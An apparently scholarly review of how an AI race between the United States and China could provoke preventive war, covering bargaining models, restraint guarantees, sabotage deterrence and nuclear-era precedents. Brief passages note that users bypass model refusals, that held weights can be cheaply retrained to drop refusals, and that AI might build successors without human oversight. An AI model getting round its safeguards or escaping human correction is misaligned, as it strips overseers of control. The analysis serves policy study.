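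Powell also adapts his argument to a country with rival factions. In this version, the faction in power may prefer war because victory would help it keep power, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. Inspecting a foreign laboratory would not remove that motive.

They also would not make it cheaper to keep up with a rival. In most bargaining models, deterring an attack costs nothing. Powell drops this assumption and shows that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence indefinitely, even if it is confident that deterrence would work. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that if the United States had to stay ahead of Soviet nuclear forces for ever, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A state behind in AI could reason similarly if it had to keep rebuilding its submarines, networks and missiles in response to an opponent's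 discoveries. Verification could help by sparing it from preparing for weapons that the leader was not building.

### When the leader chooses the shift, or hides it

So far this section has treated the shift in power as happening on its own, like the growth of a rival's population. But a government chooses to build a military AI programme, and it may try to do so in secret. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) builds on models that account for both the choice and the secrecy.

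In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that chooses whether to invest in new military power and a rival that sees the choice only imperfectly. If the rival could see the investment and would attack in response, investing would be pointless, so the state would not invest and there would be no war. When the rival cannot see clearly, the state would be tempted to arm in secret if the rival never attacked without proof, but if the state always armed in secret, the rival would do better to attack at once. So the state sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks, and it may attack a state that has not armed. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

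Inspections can help keep the peace if the leader can choose not to make the shift in power, because the prospect of being found out may persuade it to hold back. The laggard's inspectors then find nothing alarming. If nobody can stop the shift, finding evidence of it may start a war. For inspections to deter the leader, the laggard's threat of war must be believable, and the leader must be able to give up the military advantage without losing too much else. AI may not meet these conditions. Giving up a bomb programme does little harm to a country's civilian economy, but a leader that gave up advanced AI would also lose medicines, software and economic growth. It would therefore have to give up only the dangerous uses, and inspectors would have to distinguish those from the rest.

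In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), two states may each acquire a new weapon through their own research, spying or the spread of technology. War is more likely when the states expect a large, probable and lasting shift in power. It can break out when neither state has the weapon, when one has it, and even when both do. Their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models one state working towards a nuclear weapon while a rival receives uncertain reports of its progress. The rival watches for signs that success is near, because an early attack is wasteful if the programme might fail by itself and an attack after it has succeeded is too late.

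AI progress has no marker as clear as a stock of enriched uranium. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. This uncertainty gives a cautious government a reason to hold back, but a frightened one might attack because it could not count on a warning before it was too late. Agreed thresholds, such as a score on tests of cyber-attack ability, would help only if both states trusted the measurements and the leader could not keep a stronger model out of the tests.

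### Whether ambiguity is the main danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty is more dangerous than capability. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues covers the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most of the contributors define as AI that performs a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people do. In that period, governments know that something powerful may be coming, but not how close their rivals are or what those rivals would do with it, so they may assume the worst and act too soon. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each deeply unsure about the other, went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that it would be safer to reach AGI quickly and openly than slowly and in secret.

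Kreps uses openness to mean that governments and competing companies could see published test results, the scale of computing and basic facts about new models, but not the underlying code or data. She also expects AGI to help governments forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, which could prevent misunderstandings. The main difficulty, which she concedes, is that an open state may be at a disadvantage if the other keeps secrets, and China might decide that secrecy offered it an advantage as the first to use AGI in a crisis.

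The bargaining model supports Kreps when rivals overestimate each other. But clarity is not always safer in the model, because a laggard that thinks a decisive shift unlikely will stay at peace until it learns that the shift is coming. Kreps's preference for speed also conflicts with Powell's condition. A quick transition shortens the period of guesswork, but it also makes the shift in power steeper and leaves the leader less time to compensate its rival. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first.

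Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes within a few years, as the most recent forecasts suggest, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not governments choose to hurry, and they would have little time to build the openness her argument depends on. Openness could still be useful without extra speed, since the bargaining argument does not require the two to go together.

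### How likely an attack over AI is

Burdette and Demelash, who work at the American research organisation RAND, ask what all this implies for AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND version of the study:

- the kind of shift in power that a government expects, including its size, speed and durability
- how well an attack or other preventive action would work
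- what it would cost
- whether the government thinks that conflict with its rival, or intolerable demands from it, will come anyway.

According to the passages Clark reproduces, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, the change to be fast, and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. The variables correspond closely to the terms of the bargaining model. The first governs the laggard's future chances in a war, the second its chances now, the third the cost d, and the fourth the terms it can expect in a later peace.

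Inspections would mainly affect the first variable and perhaps the fourth. The RAND study addresses the second and third by recommending that data centres be scattered, strengthened and backed up with spares, so that an attacker could not stop AGI by destroying a few sites. This would reduce the temptation to attack but make inspection harder. Inspectors can count the chips in ten large campuses more easily than in several hundred protected ones, and a leader that moved its computing underground might look as if it were preparing for war. A leader could reduce the problem by declaring new sites as it built them, though this would reveal where they were.

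Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be relatively more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* keeps both conclusions. The second reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks. A state that already has AGI is the declining power if its rival is about to get it too, because its advantage will shrink. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so fear of decline could grow in Washington as well as in Beijing. A leader with this fear would want evidence about what the laggard was building, so inspections would probably have to work in both directions.

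Burdette and Demelash base this judgement on a framework and scenarios, and they do not claim to have measured the probability. They also assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask about its political consequences, so they do not estimate how likely that progress is. A low probability of war between nuclear powers is still worth reducing, and governments have other harmful options, such as sabotage or reckless racing, that are easier to begin.

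### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, 2025) models the incentive to race as a simple game. Two countries each choose an ordinary pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit A and the second a smaller benefit B. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents disasters such as losing control of AI or its misuse to make weapons.

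In this example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one in four. The table gives each country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is larger.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ordinary pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

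With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept silent. With a cost of 3, each country does best to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is keeping the ordinary pace or accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and show that the prisoner's dilemma turns into one when c is larger than (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the advantage gained by accelerating alone.

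In a prisoner's dilemma played once, verification alone achieves nothing. A government with perfect proof that its rival was going slowly would still accelerate, because accelerating would give it 7 instead of 6. In the coordination game, proof can decide the outcome. With the numbers in the table, a government should keep the ordinary pace only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below one in three. Reliable inspections could bring a suspicious government's estimate below that level.

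Reassurance that a lead would not bring a decisive military advantage could also change which game the two countries are playing. The prospect of such an advantage is one of the main reasons the value of being first, A, would be much larger than the value of being second, B. If both governments came to believe that A was 7 and B was 4, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2 to 0.75, below the small shared cost of 1, and they would have a reason to go slowly together. Evidence that nuclear deterrence would survive, or that the country in second place would share in the benefits, might therefore slow the race without any inspection of the rival's speed.

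Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if many more rounds are likely and a slower pace brings good returns. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish a country that cheats. It also depends on each country noticing that the other has accelerated.

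The game is simpler than the contest between the United States and China. It gives both countries the same payoffs, the same beliefs about risk and equal chances when they move at the same pace, although the United States has several times as much computing power. It also assumes that somebody is certain to reach AGI and that the second country gains nothing by learning from the first. Abraham and colleagues list most of these simplifications as topics for later work. A laggard that expects to lose an ordinary race might accelerate even if it accepts that acceleration is dangerous, while a leader with a comfortable margin might be able to slow down first.

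Another RAND model gives a bleaker result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has the United States and China choose between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. So does repeated play, which makes the rivalry less stable here but can support cooperation in the game of Abraham and colleagues. The two models agree more closely about shared danger. Root finds that the accumulating risk of catastrophe from misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI could create conditions for cooperation on preventing its spread. Each government would then need to know whether the other was complying while there was still time to respond, because a report of cheating would be useless once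 the rival had built AGI.

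## Theory: promises and threats offered in place of inspection

Inspectors cannot examine a decision that a future government has not yet made, so proposals for dealing with the leader's intentions try to change what it will want or be able to do once it is far ahead. The leader could accept a heavy penalty for breaking its word, or build AI and weapons that are useless for conquest. Its rival could threaten to sabotage the leader's programme before the lead becomes decisive. These proposals still depend on checks, but the checks would cover things that exist now, such as deposits, weapons and data centres, instead of intentions.

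### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest want the United States to consider a policy of restraint in which it would not threaten a rival's survival, even if AI made that easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, because the United States would suffer heavy losses in a preventive war even if it won. They add that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

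China would have two reasons to doubt such a promise. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that evidence about the leader today may mean little once the leader is much stronger, because a government that respects its rivals while they can hurt it may behave differently when they no longer can. The second is that penalties would weaken as the leader's economy grew. A fine equal to 10 percent of that economy today would be only 1 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

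The other reason is the type-shift problem. Political scientists use "type" for a state's hidden characteristics, such as its appetite for domination, and most signalling models assume that a state's type never changes. In practice, elections replace governments, so a rival that fully trusts today's president has learned little about the next one. Officials may also become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

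### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon's bargaining game showed that costless promises are uninformative, so Patell and Guest ask what kind of cost would make a promise of restraint believable. They adapt another of Fearon's models, about how a state shows that it is willing to fight. In their version, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the laggard does not. The leader chooses a signal, and the laggard then attacks or waits. If the laggard waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

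Each side loses c in a war. If the leader uses its advantage, the laggard loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D from doing so, and a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero. Suppose c is 20 and V_B and V_D are both 100. The table shows how four kinds of cost would work.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it make the promise safe to believe? |
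|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Reputation lost by breaking a public vow | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on mobilising troops | No, at any price |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad | No, at any price |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third country | Yes, if the deposit is at least 100 |

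Tying hands works by changing the leader's later incentive to break its promise. If the penalty for breaking it were 60, an aggressive leader would still gain 40 overall by doing so, and the laggard can work this out. If the penalty is at least as large as V_D, an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its promise. The laggard can then wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces, because both kinds would keep the promise.

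Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be so large. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other states usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. The United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it might prefer being rich and admired to ruling by force, but that loss alone would probably be too small to make the promise credible.

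Sunk costs fail because an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one to appear restrained. In an ordinary crisis, a state that spends heavily on mobilising troops shows that it cares about the dispute, because a state that cared less would not spend the money. But when the payment is meant to show restraint, a restrained leader would pay at most 20, which is what a war would cost it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because the payment would buy it both peace now and a chance to dominate later. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way, because the leader owes them whatever it does.

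A reducible cost is one the leader can recover. The usual example is a bomb shelter, which costs money to build but saves lives if war comes, so building one makes a threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the leader would hand over something valuable and get it back by not attacking. The deposit must be as large as the penalty for breaking a vow would be, but it does not depend on voters or allies getting angry.

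These signals restrain an aggressive leader without revealing that it is aggressive. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might fear leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might catch up. If it feared this at least as much as war, and would lose at least 120 by breaking the promise, it would rather fight now than accept the restriction. Its refusal to make the promise would then reveal that it is aggressive. But the laggard could infer this only if it already knew how much the leader feared leaving its advantage unused, which is another question about intentions.

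### How much reassurance the laggard needs

The laggard in the example loses 20 by fighting and 100 if the leader dominates it, so it should wait as long as it thinks the chance of domination is 20 percent or less. Patell and Guest write this limit as c/V_B and apply it to the type-shift problem. If a restrained leader had a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk would pass 20 percent in the fifth year. A penalty of 100 or more would still restrain a leader that had turned aggressive, unless it also valued domination more than its predecessors had expected.

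The same limit shows why uncertainty makes restraint easier. Suppose the laggard sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the leader would then get one, and a 70 percent chance that the leader would use it for conquest. The chance of domination is 34 percent, so the laggard attacks. If gestures of restraint reduce the last figure to 40 percent, the chance of domination falls to just below 20 percent and the laggard waits, even though the leader is far from proving that it is harmless.

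Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and use diplomacy to repeat its assurances and find out whether its rivals believe them. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Congress could demand a larger say in decisions to attack and more information about special access programmes, the most secret American weapons projects.

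The wording of such laws would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about any combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members, and can keep renewing that restriction.

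A rival can read American laws and model specifications, and it can see who gets appointed. It cannot easily see whether a secret weapons programme obeys the rules, and it would have to judge whether Congress would enforce them. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also frighten the rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think none of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might be.

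### Guarantees built into AI models

A leader could go further and make domination impossible for itself, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One kind limits the capabilities of the leader's AI so that it could not design a disarming weapon or break into a rival's command network. The other shapes the AI's propensities, or what it tends to do, so that it would have these skills but refuse to use them for conquest, even if its own government ordered it to.

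Developers cannot yet build models that lack dangerous skills or models that reliably refuse to use them. Such skills tend to appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable because users often find ways to make models do what their makers tried to prevent. Governments may also resist such limits, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic sought them for military uses of its models.

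The laggard would have to verify that every advanced model it knew about was safe and that the leader had no others. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so inspectors would have to keep confirming that nobody had altered the known models since they were last tested. To rule out unknown models, inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute throughout the United States. Limits built into chips could help enforce a guarantee, but their designers think the technology may need several years of development.

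Even if inspectors could examine every model, a model that refuses to design weapons may still discover a new material or a better sensor, which engineers could use in a weapon without further help from AI. This dual-use problem would force the leader either to accept a large gap in its guarantee or to stop its AI from doing much useful science.

The other problem is succession. AI already helps to build new AI, so a model that refuses to help with conquest must also refuse to build a successor that would help, and each successor would need the same rule. Patell and Guest warn that such a rule could be dangerous. A permanent rule would take away some of safety researchers' ability to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

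### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three devices that they present as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds an asset until the owner has met its obligations. The leader would place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. The leader could use the chips remotely for ordinary work, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked a rival.

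Chips suit this purpose because the leader never has to take them back. A cash deposit must eventually go back to its owner, and an aggressive leader could wait until then to attack. But the chip deposit would have to keep growing. If the leader placed half its compute abroad and its total compute then doubled each year, the deposit would shrink to an eighth of the total after two years. A leader powerful enough to dominate its rival might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

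Escrow would need less intrusive verification than a guarantee about models. Inspectors in the host country could count the chips and check that they worked. The laggard would still need an estimate of the leader's total compute to judge how much losing the chips would hurt. It would also need to believe that the host would carry out the penalty even under American pressure.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only under certain conditions, such as after an enemy has attacked. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. Nuclear powers already fit some weapons with electronic locks that stop officers from using them without authorisation, but the government can still fire them. A rival would have to confirm that each shield was restricted, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements. Shields would also have to make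 up a large part of the arsenal, or the leader could attack with its other weapons.

A shield must also detect correctly whether an attack has taken place. Its owner could feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit might be easier to agree on. A missile that switched off when it entered the rival's airspace would only need to detect its own location.

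Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But withdrawing mistaken sanctions is easier than recovering from the loss of military computers in a crisis. The leader would therefore demand near-certainty that nobody could fake the signal, while the laggard would want proof that the leader could not disable the switch or build a second set of data centres without one.

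### The threat of sabotage

The lagging state could keep the ability to wreck the leader's AI programme, and threaten to use it, instead of relying on the leader's promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI. The methods would range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects this response, none should make such a bid.

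MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower had a secure second strike. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage under MAIM would respond to a rival's research, before the rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

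A state that relied on MAIM would need to know what its rival's computers were doing, but not what its rival intended, because it would treat the attempt to gain sole control as the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without people rather than helping human researchers. The state would have to notice this, tell it apart from ordinary work in data centres that serve the public, and find the sites. After an attack, it would have to find out whether the project had stopped or moved elsewhere.

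Outsiders would struggle to recognise the trigger, because a laboratory could move from heavy AI assistance to full automation by having managers approve fewer and fewer decisions, with the same chips running in the same buildings. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up progress considerably at one American laboratory while people still take part in the work.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service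 and attacks because it thinks superintelligence is near. Watching more closely is also dangerous, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

Even fairly good intelligence would lead to many mistaken attacks if recursions were rare. Suppose the chance of a secret recursion is 10 percent, and spies would detect 80 percent of real ones but raise a false alarm in 20 percent of the other cases. They would raise a correct alarm 8 percent of the time and a false alarm 18 percent of the time. A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong more than two times in three.

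### The critics and the reply

In the best-known criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND doubt that the threat is believable. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat might also fail to deter, because a government loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well take the chance of continuing. If it reaches superintelligence before the attack comes, it might be able to block the attack.

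Rehman and colleagues also fear that MAIM would make war more likely. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which nobody could tell when the critical moment had come, so each side would watch the other with great suspicion and might act on a misreading. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja also answer David Abecassis, who argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond.

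Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers the critics describe come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect governments to spy on rivals' laboratories and prepare to sabotage them anyway, and say MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and eventually inspections. They think most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

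That comparison helps them less than it seems to, because a vague red line causes fewer problems when crossing it is obvious. A country whose power grid fails knows at once that something has happened, even if it does not know who did it. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and the rival might learn of it only when the results appeared.

The two sides disagree about how many targets an attacker would need to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a few weak points: data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, laboratories with lax security, and fragile supply chains for advanced chips. The RAND argument assumes that an attacker would have to destroy most of the rival's AI industry. Delaying one project by a few months would take far less destruction, but in the bargaining model the laggard gains little from a short delay if the shift in power happens anyway.

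Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would keep racing regardless if it expected its rivals to respond with escalating sabotage. They argue that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because it would have to spend money protecting its programme, which would slow it down. They add that if such a state refused all talks and inspections and heavily protected its data centres, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This is a risky inference, because a peaceful state that feared sabotage would protect its data centres too.

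MAIM therefore requires inspectors to verify the use claim, the hardest of the physical claims to check from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept inspections once they see that the alternative is sabotage, and they suggest checking chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM depends on outsiders being able to detect some level of progress at which stopping the project would still prevent AI smarter than people.

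### Making an attack less attractive

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI programmes into three groups. A state can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation so that an attack would bring the attacker too much harm, or reassure and reward its rival so that peace looks better than war. He draws these from older theories of deterrence and expects states to combine them.

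Protection includes guarding, hiding and strengthening data centres and keeping spare capacity. It can also include striking the rival's means of attack first, which risks starting the war it is meant to prevent. Ordinary protection does not require the state to verify anything about its rival, but it is expensive, and one unprotected weak point may waste the money spent on the others.

Threats of retaliation cost less, at least for a state that already has strong armed forces. They work better against large missile attacks, which the victim could trace easily, than against cyber-attacks, sabotage and assassination, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. To retaliate against a hidden attacker, the victim would have to verify who was responsible. Mueller recommends better tools for tracing attacks because such tools would threaten nobody.

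Rewards and reassurance could include joint AI projects, more openness, or leaving one's own data centres deliberately vulnerable, as MAIM requires. Mueller thinks this approach may work better with other countries than between Washington and Beijing, at least for now. Rivals judge a state by its actions more than its words, and promises of benefits can be broken. He therefore prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, because each side can verify the arrangement by checking whether the benefits still arrive.

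These approaches interfere with each other. A leading state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them open to sabotage as a sign of good faith. Sharing technology may ease a rival's fears but also improve its ability to attack. Mueller also warns American officials against exaggerating what AGI could do in war, because deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Companies seeking investors have a strong reason to exaggerate, and the government has limited influence over them.

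Mueller does not assume that China wants to attack. Its leaders might let the Americans make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and put them to use faster. He also expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thought economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts are right, these policies will have less time to take effect.

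Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as a fuller alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state control of the others.

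If he is right, neither side needs much proof of the other's intentions, because each would have time to notice a danger and adapt. The promise not to attack would still be cheap talk, and intelligence would have to be good enough to tell steady progress from a sudden jump. The advice to keep up is also easier for the leader to follow than for the laggard. The United States can choose to invest enough to stay level, but China has about a seventh as much compute and cannot close that gap by choice alone.

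In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that American policy centre on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the AI race. The United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that its rivals might build. Frelinger and Mueller model this strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

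Rideout requires little verification by the United States, since its purpose is to cope with whatever a rival does. China would still want to check which countermeasures the United States was building. Better protection for American networks would not threaten China much, but a missile shield that could stop Chinese retaliation would, even if Washington called it defensive. China could follow the same strategy by making its submarines, mobile launchers and command networks harder to find and destroy. It would then depend less on American promises and more on its own tests of whether its forces would survive.

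## Behaviour: how leaders facing a rising rival have acted, in history and in war games

No government has yet gone to war to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI. The closest evidence is how governments acted when a rival was working toward nuclear weapons, which also relied on dual-use technology and promised a large shift in power. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and describes several more that governments planned but did not carry out. In most of the peacetime cases, a stronger state wanted to stop a weaker one from catching up, so there are few precedents for a state that is behind attacking the one that is ahead.

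### The end of the American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It had poor information about the Soviet programme. In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely take place in mid-1953, but it happened the next month. Some American officials then wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. The Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, argued for this in a public speech in August 1950, which President Truman's government disowned.

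Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950. They estimated that the available atomic weapons would not force the Soviet government to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower formally ruled out preventive war in 1954. Both presidents were alarmed and badly informed, with no inspections to reassure them, but they held back because an attack looked costly and unlikely to work.

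In those years the Soviet Union was behind, and it did not attack either. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, used spies inside the American project and kept a large army within reach of western Europe. This is the nearest historical match to China's position in AI, but the comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union could not destroy American bomb factories, while a state with long-range missiles could attack its rival's facilities.

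In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb, which used uranium, in October 1964. Satellite photographs had shown by that summer that a test site was almost ready, but analysts did not expect a test that year and thought the first bomb would use plutonium.

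These errors mattered less than American officials' view of what a Chinese bomb would change. A 1964 State Department study concluded that it would not alter the balance of power much, and President Johnson's advisers preferred to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation. In 1969 the Soviet Union, by then China's enemy, also considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites. Chinese officials who worry about what a stronger power might do with an AI lead can therefore recall that two superpowers considered bombing their country's nuclear weapons programme.

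### An inspected reactor: Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful use only. The reactor was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Israel knew where the reactor was, who had built it and that inspectors could visit, and Iraq was not on the verge of building a bomb.

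Israel's distrust of Iraq's intentions outweighed anything the inspectors could report. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Saddam Hussein's government made hostile statements while the reactor was being built. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Fuhrmann thinks that long rivalries lead governments to assume the worst about everything the other side does, which limits how much inspections can reassure them.

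Israel also had reasons to strike that did not depend on misreading Iraq. Inspectors could confirm in 1981 that nobody was diverting material, but not that Iraq would still admit them in 1985, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. Israel had a deadline as well, because bombing a reactor after it had started up could spread radioactive material. Similar problems would arise with data centres, because a clean inspection report covers only the work done so far, and a state that feared a particular training run would want to strike before it finished.

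Fuhrmann's survey includes other cases that allow a rough comparison between inspected and uninspected programmes.

| Target | Who attacked or considered it | Inspection at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Visits by American scientists, none by the IAEA | No attack |
| Chinese nuclear sites, 1969 | Soviet Union | None | No attack |
| Y Plant, South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | None | Washington declined to help; no attack |
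| Kahuta, Pakistan, 1980s | India | None | India approved a raid and cancelled it |
| North Korean nuclear plants, 1994 | United States | IAEA inspectors, who found irregularities | Negotiated deal |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel | None; Syria had kept the reactor secret | Israel destroyed it |

Israel destroyed both an inspected reactor and a secret one, while four uninspected programmes were not attacked. These cases are too few to show how much inspection lowers the risk of attack, and governments may have accepted inspectors more readily where they already felt safe.

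Inspections helped to start the North Korean nuclear crisis. The IAEA detected irregularities and called for special inspections, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American Secretary of Defense, later wrote that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The bargaining model predicts this danger when inspectors discover that a shift in power really is coming. But the discovery also gave diplomats time to negotiate a settlement, which held for some years.

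The two Israeli raids were possible partly because Iraq and Syria each concentrated their nuclear work at one main site. Scholars disagree about how much the Osirak raid achieved. France stopped helping Iraq's programme, but Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and some of its facilities survived the 1991 war because the United States did not know about them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

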